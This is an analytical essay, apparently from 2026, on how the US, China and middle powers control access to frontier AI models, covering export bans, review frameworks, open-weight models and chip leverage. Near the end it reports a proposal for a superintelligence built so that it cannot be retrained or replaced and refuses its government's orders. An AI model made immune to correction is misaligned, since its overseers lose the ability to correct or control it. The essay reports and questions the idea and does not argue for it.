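Rozenshtein takes the government's case more seriously. Export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But that would justify blocking only those answers. To ban foreigners from using the model at all, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.

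A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The controls ended a week later, so the court may not rule on whether the order was legal. Congress could settle that question in the government's favour. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Such a law would make a lasting ban much easier to defend.

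### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this for the moment but did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default". The government approved a broad launch on July 8.

No order required OpenAI to wait. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier had shown other developers what might happen if they refused. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said that the White House now decided which companies got early access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice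 themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases.

On paper, the system is voluntary. An executive order of June 2 asked for a framework under which companies could submit models for review before release, and specified that nothing in the order authorised mandatory licensing. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. They showed it to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework made public.

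Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework, citing several people briefed on White House meetings. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release, and during that time even the developer's employees have limited access to it. "Trusted partners" can also use some models early. The framework doesn't apply to open models.

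Foreign governments don't know whether they can become trusted partners. Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, listed this as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October. He noted that the framework was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. If only Americans qualify, and their early access starts with the review, a foreign company will get each new model at least a month after some of its American competitors.

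The government has made little visible use of these powers since the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and no second ban on foreigners appears to have followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security no longer has an export category for model weights, but it can still send a letter like the one in June.

### What happened to the G7 allies

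During the ban, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. On June 16 the New York Post quoted an unnamed American official who called an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical". Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) reproduces the article.

Reuters gave a more hopeful account the same day, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Three diplomatic sources said that G7 leaders had discussed access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick at their summit in France. The partners could be countries or companies. The White House said it had an open line of communication with its allies. Reuters neither confirmed the refusal nor reported an American offer.

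Both accounts fit what happened next. Britain got no exemption, but it regained access to Fable 5 two weeks later along with everyone else. Officials had told British reporters that a worldwide reversal was more likely than special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

American organisations, however, regained access to Mythos 5 before allies did. Anthropic was still talking to the government about foreign partners when the controls ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still seeking access on July 1 and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

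### A security review or a lasting power

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, describes the ban as a possible overreaction to a security problem rather than a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The timing supports this, since the order followed a specific report and ended soon after Anthropic fixed the reported fault. A government that wanted to keep Fable 5 from foreigners would have had little reason to allow worldwide sales after 18 days.

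The order's focus on foreigners seems to count against this reading, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. But officials may have barred foreigners simply because export controls were the quickest tool they had. Congress had not set up a process for withdrawing a dangerous model from everybody. This explanation makes their motives less worrying, but officials could still use export controls in the next emergency and cut off foreigners first.

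The government may also have wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern for security. Ball noted that the same administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China. If the quarrel was the real cause, we can infer little from the ban about how Washington will treat foreigners. But officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so the quarrel can't be the whole explanation.

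The harm to American companies helps to explain why the ban was short. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so the ban also cut off American companies that were using a model to find flaws in their own software. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies to work out whether any foreign nationals could use the two models through their systems, and to prepare for controls on other models. If companies identify these users and AI developers learn to check nationality, a future ban could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers' access.

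A long ban would still hurt American research by shutting foreign employees out of the models they were building. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go home. The government could avoid much of this damage by licensing foreign employees and barring only foreign customers. The June episode is therefore good evidence that Washington can exclude foreigners at a few hours' notice, but not that it wants to do so permanently.

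### Why access might become scarce anyway

Access to the strongest models could shrink even if no government tries to exclude anyone. Anton Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* argues that access to the best models will soon be scarce and selective. Leicht wrote it after Anthropic had limited access to the first Mythos, but before the government banned foreigners from using its successor.

Developers have good security reasons to give a dangerous model to defenders before anyone else, and the government has good reason to make that practice a rule. American intelligence agencies may also know of software flaws they want to exploit before a public model helps everyone repair them. Developers also lose money if competitors can copy a new model within months by distillation, so they will probably screen their customers more strictly.

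Leicht also thinks a shortage of computing power will limit access. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, so it wants as many customers as possible. An AI company needs chips for every answer, and a new customer may take capacity from an existing one. Better methods don't solve this problem. They may make the abilities of Mythos cheap next year, but its successor will probably cost more to run than Mythos does now, and Leicht believes competing companies and countries will need the best model available.

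Officials could restrict access further for political reasons. Once they control access for security reasons, they can use that control as leverage in other disputes. The Trump administration already links unrelated issues, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence in trade negotiations.

Leicht expects each new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would wait a few months and then mostly get limited products such as chatbots. If the wait were six months and a new model appeared every six months, a foreign start-up would always be one generation behind.

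The government became involved within weeks, as Leicht expected, but the delays have been shorter than in this scenario. The public waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return, and the government approved the general release of GPT-5.6 12 days after its limited launch. Mythos 5 fits the argument better, because Anthropic never offered it to the public and American organisations regained access first.

Rationing could harm foreign AI development even if ordinary users noticed nothing. A laboratory that relied on AI models to do research would need thousands of copies running day and night. A country's laboratories might be unable to buy nearly that much access, even if every phone there had a chatbot. But Leicht expects old models to reach almost everyone eventually, so this forecast is milder than one in which the leaders shut others out permanently.

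### Foreign customers and open models

American companies want to sell abroad, and the government usually wants to help them. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the ban undermined the administration's campaign to export American AI. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, after investors valued it at $965 billion, and a company is a riskier investment if the government can suddenly ban its best product.

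Leicht agrees that this commercial interest could protect foreigners. An allied country could offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their best models. If Washington tried to cut that country off, the companies would fight to save their investment. But commercial interest protects foreigners less while chips are scarce. If American customers would buy everything a company's chips can produce, losing foreign customers costs it relatively little.

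The other reply is that foreigners can use open models, which Washington can't switch off. An essay in Lawfare reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. In 2026 they handled about 61 per cent of the traffic among the top models. These figures probably overstate the shift, because they leave out the many customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, they show that plenty of users already find Chinese models good enough.

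In comments quoted by Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht accepts that Chinese models are an attractive back-up for some purposes, but doubts that they will deter Washington from restricting access, because no other country comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. A country can download a model for free, but it still needs chips to run thousands of copies.

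Open models also protect a country only while somebody keeps publishing good ones. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that American officials were already "flirting with restrictions on open source" by August, though they have little power over what Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba publish. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, a laboratory without access to American models would have to rely on ageing open models, and its loss would grow from the 13-month case towards the 30-month one.

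## What China does about other developers

Chinese companies currently do more than anyone else to keep other countries close to the frontier. For example, a laboratory in Brazil or Poland can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi. The forecast is that China will help shut such laboratories out. Since China controls none of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, it could help most if its companies stopped publishing model weights.

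### Why Chinese companies give their models away

One reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights is a shortage of chips. A company that sells access to a model needs chips for every answer, but users who download the weights supply their own. Moonshot can have users all over the world and keep its scarce chips for training. Foreign customers may also dislike sending their data to a company in China, which they can avoid by running a downloaded model on their own machines.

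A company whose models lag behind also loses little by publishing their weights. Customers who pay for a closed model tend to want the strongest one, which is American. Such a company can attract more users by giving its model away, and the weights contain little that Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't work out themselves. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology changes fast, and that openness attracts talented engineers.

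Outside developers also improve the models they download. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares official releases with versions that other developers had trained further. At every model size, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and small models gained the most.

The government has its own reasons for allowing this. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents link openness to three aims: getting more people to build on shared software, setting common technical standards, and depending less on foreign technology. Openness had already helped Huawei with the last of these. After American restrictions cut the company off from parts of Google's Android system, it and other Chinese companies could build on an open operating system that Washington couldn't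 withdraw. President Xi endorsed open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026.

### Whether American controls made China more open

Jin and colleagues looked for signs that American restrictions had encouraged this openness. They counted how often developers in each country "forked" language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by making their own copies, usually to change them. Around major American policy decisions, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the United States, or about one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around the controls on advanced chips. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

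The study then traced who used the results. Researchers in the two countries, including company researchers, mentioned Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. American patents often mentioned American models but hardly ever mentioned Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies omit the names out of legal caution, so the patents understate how much these companies rely on Chinese models.

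These findings are correlations. Both governments encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, so the controls can't have started the policy. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls of October 2022, and DeepSeek released R1 a week after the AI Diffusion Rule, which makes the effects of these releases hard to separate from those of the controls. Comparing the two countries removes any effect that was equal in both, but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese developers had an extra reason to turn to open models. Forks also measure what developers use, which doesn't explain why Moonshot or Alibaba publishes its models.

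Chinese companies had other reasons to make this choice, but the controls probably reinforced it. If so, US efforts to slow China have made it harder to restrain other developers.

### The draft controls of October 2026

In June 2026 Chinese officials began private talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ran from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The commerce ministry led the talks and consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned tighter controls could slow innovation and drive away foreign users.

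On October 16 the government published a draft that was much closer to the mild option. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and that most other AI technology could still be exported freely.

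荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for a Chinese magazine, sets out the thresholds for restriction. A model's core technology is restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Systems in which 60 or more agents work together are also restricted if they meet standards for speed and consistency.

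| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Share weights that are already public | Not covered |
| Publish a new open model that meets a threshold | Automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model in its own data centre abroad | Simplified licence |
| Transfer ownership of unpublished restricted technology to a foreigner | Full licence |
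| Export a model trained on the state's most sensitive data | Prohibited |

The computing threshold is the same as in the American Diffusion Rule, which also exempted open weights. The top-ten condition suggests that Beijing wants control over whatever is most valuable at the time, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in 2025. A model that could help build a weapon could drop off the list once ten better models exist, even though it would be just as dangerous.

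China is mainly worried about American buyers. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The draft would cover such deals because it applies when foreigners gain control of a company with restricted technology. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of economics, told Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) that the list could stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. The ministry denied that it was targeting any particular country.

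Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on October 16, although the ministries were still accepting public comments on the draft rules until November 15. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed their registrations within a week. MiniMax's registration covers open publication and overseas licensing of some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster told companies to carry on selling "as usual".

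So far the draft is poor evidence that China will shut out other countries. It would make it hard for Meta to buy a Chinese laboratory, but a student in São Paulo could still download Kimi. The draft matters mainly because officials would hear about each powerful open model before publication. If they wanted to stop one, they could make the automatic licence discretionary without building a new system.

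### Rare earths as a way to hit back

China also has a chokepoint, since it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. On October 9, 2025 it announced that some foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship goods between foreign countries. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* identifies this as the first use of such powers in China's export controls. The rules covered certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even if these made up only 0.1 per cent of the value. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* explains that the rules also covered goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The United States uses the same legal method to control chips made in Taiwan.

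Under the rules, officials would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses, according to Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025). The rules would therefore have allowed Beijing to hold up supplies to a chip factory in Taiwan or a military AI project in France.

But China used the rules to bargain with Washington. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American Affiliates Rule, issued ten days earlier. The two governments soon suspended both measures. China kept working on enforcement, and in June 2026 the commerce ministry improved its system for handling reports of violations of the controls on strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting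 regime for export control*.

Restricting rare earth exports would be a clumsy way for China to exclude a particular AI developer. Chip factories serve customers everywhere, so cutting off their materials would also reduce the supply of foreign chips that Chinese companies want. Other countries could also build their own refineries, though this would take years. The threat of restrictions is more useful for defence, because it can make a complete American embargo very expensive. This helps explain how China could stay in an AI oligopoly without controlling the best chips.

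### Whether Beijing is aiming at superintelligence

China has little reason to help guard a technology it isn't trying to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In the United States, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to develop artificial general intelligence.

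Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet both targets with AI well short of superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities.

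If the main cause is Beijing's preference for useful applications, Chinese developers would spend extra chips on serving customers and automating factories. If the main cause is a shortage of chips, they would spend many of the extra chips on larger training runs, and China would look much more like the United States. Moonshot relies on overseas data centres to keep releasing models close to the frontier, which supports the second explanation, at least for that company.

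Some company leaders have said they want to go further. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that the goal was superintelligence. Liang has described general intelligence as DeepSeek's aim. American executives say similar things, partly to attract investors and staff, so these statements are weak evidence about the Chinese state. A more concrete sign is AsiaOne's report that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

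The evidence fits a Chinese government that wants strong AI and fears falling far behind, but has not organised the country around superintelligence. China could also be hiding such a project, since it has much less computing power than the United States and so has good reason not to announce a race. A secret project would still need many chips and leading researchers, which would be hard to take from commercial laboratories without anyone noticing.

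Beijing could also change its mind fairly quickly, because the engineers, power stations and data centres it needs for wide adoption of AI would be useful in a race for superintelligence. An American breakthrough might persuade it to combine them for that race. Until something does, China gains more from having many countries use its models than from helping Washington shut those countries out of AI development.

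### When China might stop publishing

Chinese companies would have the most reason to stop publishing their models' weights if they took the lead. If a Chinese laboratory six months ahead of every American one published its weights, American companies would have the same model that day and, on the 2025 figures, about five times as many chips to run it on. If AI was doing most AI research by then, they would also have about five times as many automated researchers, and China could soon fall behind. OpenAI made a similar change in 2020, when it withheld the weights of GPT-3 for commercial and safety reasons after publishing those of GPT-2 the year before. Some Chinese companies already keep their best models closed, as Baidu does with ERNIE 5.0.

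Chinese companies' openness today is weak evidence of what China would do with a superintelligence, because they are publishing while they are behind, and the forecast concerns a time when they might not be.

Open publication could end sooner if it endangered China itself. If a downloadable model could find software flaws as well as Mythos does, criminals could use it to attack Chinese banks, and the government couldn't recall it. The October draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. Beijing might start by making companies remove these abilities before publishing a model, which would still leave foreign laboratories with most of what they need. But if outsiders could easily train the abilities back in, Beijing would have to block the whole release.

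The third possibility is a bargain with Washington. American controls on model access can't achieve much while a nearly equal Chinese model is free to download, so Beijing could demand a lot in return for ending such releases, most obviously chips. China would lose influence in countries that use its models but gain something its developers badly need. But Washington would be strengthening its main rival to weaken countries that worry it much less, which makes sense only if it fears misuse of open models more than it fears China.

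The security danger seems likely to come first of the three, because models with dangerous cyber abilities already exist. It also doesn't require a Chinese lead or trust between the two governments.

Several changes would show that Beijing was restricting foreign access to Chinese models. The final rules might drop the automatic licence for open models, or officials might delay the licence for a leading release. Chinese companies might also sell access to their best models while publishing only older ones. If several companies began waiting a year to publish their best models, all at about the same time, government pressure would be a likely cause. Ending foreign access to their APIs as well would be a much stronger sign, because foreigners could then neither use those models nor copy them by distillation.

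Any of these steps could still be part of China's rivalry with the United States. We could tell whether China had joined a common effort to exclude others by how it treated countries that pose no threat to it. If it had joined, it would refuse to sell Brazil a model or Huawei chips even when the sale would be profitable, and the United States would not make the sale instead. The Soviet Union and the United States showed roughly this restraint with uranium enrichment plants in 1975. In 2026, China and the United States are still competing for Brazil's business.

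## How other countries are drawn in, kept out or able to resist

The United States and China now compete for other countries through coalitions. The American one, Pax Silica, is a non-binding framework for securing the minerals, chips, energy and infrastructure that AI needs. The Chinese one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based on a treaty and has its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States has begun to press countries to choose between them.

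### What each coalition offers and asks

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel started Pax Silica in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the European Union's signature on June 25, when the United States was still barring Europeans from Anthropic's two newest models.

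In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They also agree to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to work together to keep sensitive technology away from outsiders.

The practical benefits have been modest so far. Members can share in investment projects. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, announced $50 million for a platform to speed shipments of AI goods through Panama. In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement from Helberg's department. The statement commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*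 (2026).

The World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi promised the developing world a total of 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the members' stated aims as international cooperation and safe, fair AI. These aims don't require members to refuse American technology.

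China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models, such as Kimi, but countries can download these without joining anything. Membership mainly adds goodwill in Beijing and a voice in setting standards.

### The pressure to choose

When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Eight months later, American officials had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters obtained the draft, and TechCentral carried its report. The officials wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. A US official told Reuters that the letter's point was "you can't have it both ways", though the draft did not mention China.

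Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent, and the State Department would not discuss it. By October the department was taking a similar position in public. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the department's view that trusted partners can't be "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", by which it means AI in general. This is slightly softer than the draft letter, because a country could keep its seat in WAICO and argue that it does little there.

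Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join the first and to Shanghai three weeks later to join the second. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and both sides have invested there, so neither relationship is easy to give up. Its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley", and Chinese companies invested $2.8 billion in the country in 2025.

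In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described American signals that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay in both the American and Chinese groups. It apparently still belonged to both in November, when the Astana Times published *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the rivalry gives such "swing countries" bargaining power, much like India had when the superpowers competed to sell reactors.

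Threats can also put countries off. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes the China analyst Rui Ma, who argued that the letter would let China present itself as the more open partner.

Washington has formed a smaller group inside Pax Silica. On November 15 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They agreed on which kinds of technology and infrastructure to protect, called for stronger enforcement of each country's own controls, and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted no trade bans or treaty obligations. *San Francisco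 Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, nevertheless called the declaration a blockade by an "exclusive small circle".

### Whether the coalitions stop anyone from building frontier AI

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without a bomb promised never to build one, but countries that join Pax Silica or WAICO make no such promise about training frontier models. The *Pax Silica Declaration* even lists "frontier foundation models" among the things members might work on together. So far, the coalitions mostly influence whose AI a country uses.

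Joining a coalition doesn't guarantee access to chips either. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but four days later the remote access rule began to require chip licences for Singaporean companies, as it does for companies from Indonesia and Brazil, which joined WAICO. American officials decide who gets chips by judging how likely the chips are to reach China, and which coalition a country has joined seems to matter much less.

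The coalitions could still make exclusion easier later. A country that has built its government and industry on American models has more to lose if Washington cuts it off. If Washington demanded that partners stop using Chinese models, the partners' laboratories would lose the best free models to build on. American officials already discourage countries from building their own AI infrastructure. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Helberg called digital sovereignty, the push for such home-grown infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive".

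Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, told Axios that the Anthropic ban would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open models, at least slightly. While the two superpowers compete, a country that one treats badly can turn to the other. This limits how hard either can push, so the forecast can come true only if the competition ends.

### What the chipmaking countries could withhold

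Middle powers have some leverage because the United States cannot make advanced AI chips alone. Besides Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory and Dutch lithography, American laboratories depend on specialised chemicals from Japan, as Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* points out. Two Japanese companies also make about half the world's silicon wafers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

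The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Country | What it could withhold | How soon the United States would feel it | Why it would hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips | Within weeks | Needs American help against China |
| South Korea | Fast memory | Within months | American troops help defend it |
| Japan | Wafers and chemicals | When stocks ran out | Relies on American protection |
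| Netherlands | Lithography machines, parts and servicing | Months for servicing, years for new machines | Belongs to NATO, and ASML needs American parts |

Taiwan could make the most powerful threat, but it is also the country least free to carry one out. The Netherlands is safer from attack, but refusing to sell new chipmaking machines would work slowly because factories could keep using the ones they have.

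A cut-off would also stop only the supply of new chips. If American computing power would otherwise double in the next year, a complete cut-off would leave the United States with half of what it had planned, which is as much as it started with. Its lead over other countries would shrink only if they got the missing chips instead.

This leverage will probably decline. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and both superpowers are trying to replace foreign suppliers. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers it an open question which companies will hold the positions of TSMC and ASML in the 2030s. Using the leverage might end it sooner, because if the United States lost access to Dutch machines, it would spend heavily on replacing them, as China has. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades to develop, so human engineers alone would find it very hard to replace quickly, but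 superintelligence might do it much faster. Chipmaking countries therefore have their best chance to bargain before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Ally with one superpower and hope

The simplest strategy is to support one superpower and trust it to respect its allies' sovereignty after it wins. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this "Vassal's Wager".

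The wager is attractive because an ally gives up little at first, but it succeeds only if several things go right. Suppose the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI, and a 70 per cent chance of then treating its allies well. The wager succeeds about a third of the time (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). An ally can raise the first probability by helping, but it has little influence over the other two, and its patron no longer needs it after winning. If the race ends in a war or a loss of control, the ally suffers too.

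*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* therefore recommends that middle powers make a binding agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to consent. Members would then not have to rely on the goodwill of a superpower ally. But they would have to put pressure on both superpowers at once, mainly through their control over chip supplies.

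### Trade chips, data centres and support for access

Tom Davidson, writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, argues that middle powers should demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. He thinks they can demand this because the United States needs their help to beat China. In return, they would supply chips, host data centres, invest in American AI companies and support American foreign policy.

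Davidson hopes that access to AI might be enough to keep other countries prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, expertise and customers, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain will go to factory owners, workers, experts and customers.

The bargain needs a threat behind it, and Davidson proposes that middle powers threaten to turn to China. If Washington refused them access, they would offer Beijing their chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands could conceivably do this, but Taiwan could hardly threaten to strengthen the country most likely to invade it. The State Department's demand that partners choose between the United States and China also makes the threat harder to prepare, because a country can't build ties with China as a fallback while proving that it has none.

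In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested a milder version, in which a country offers an American company a gigawatt of data centres, built within one to two years, in return for the same access as the US market. Leicht prefers contracts with companies because the US government brings unrelated disputes into negotiations. For example, American negotiators brought up food safety standards during talks on a technology deal with Britain. But equal access would not have helped during the June ban on Fable 5, when Americans lost the model too, and it would not cover a model like Mythos that never goes on general sale.

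Davidson worries that the United States, once it had superintelligence, might break its promises to other countries. One remedy would be kill switches that let allies disable American data centres. Another would be to build the superintelligence so that it refused to attack or coerce other countries, even if an American president ordered it to. This would bind the United States only if it gave up the ability to retrain or replace the system, which Davidson concedes might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also struggle to verify the arrangement.

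### Build a joint frontier developer

A middle power that trusts neither superpower could try to build its own frontier AI. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, far more than any single middle power would pay.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | 80 |
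| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that many of these figures are informed guesses. The project would need 60 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year chip allowance for a middle-tier country. Even so, rich countries could afford it together. Its cost of $125 billion a year would be about half a per cent of the combined output of the European Union, Canada and Australia. For comparison, American private investors put nearly $286 billion into AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

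The harder problem is that the United States could stop the project by refusing to sell it chips. Leicht thinks Washington might refuse allies while still selling to China. China will develop its own chips if it can't buy American ones, whereas Europe would go without. Refusing allies would be the clearest case yet of what the forecast predicts, because the United States would be cutting off a group of friendly democracies for trying to reach the frontier.

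Leicht proposes that the coalition defend itself by threatening America's supply of lithography machines and raw materials, and of memory chips if South Korea joined. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. Leicht also expects American officials to assume that the project will fail, and so not to try to stop it early. The plan therefore works best if American officials doubt the project even though European finance ministers believe in it.

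Washington could also break up the coalition by offering one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht would make members commit most of their money at the start, with no way to withdraw it. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because each still has a good relationship with Washington to protect. If all went well, the project might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. Every six months of delay before the launch would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

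Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

A cheaper option is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht sees little point in one, because if Washington locks away the best models, a follower can't see or copy them, and if Washington doesn't, buying them is cheaper. Leicht doesn't account for temporary cut-offs. A country that lost American models for a few weeks, or was threatened with losing them during a trade dispute, would be much better off with a domestic model six months behind than with none.

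### Use other countries' models well

Leicht and Dean Ball recommend a less ambitious course in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). They argue that middle powers can't win the race to build AI but could lead in adapting their governments and economies to it. These countries would import the best models, reform public services around them, and look for bottlenecks in the AI economy that their own companies could occupy. Brookings suggests that they specialize in industrial AI for closely regulated settings, where security and reliability matter more than cost. American suppliers are less dominant there, although China is already strong.

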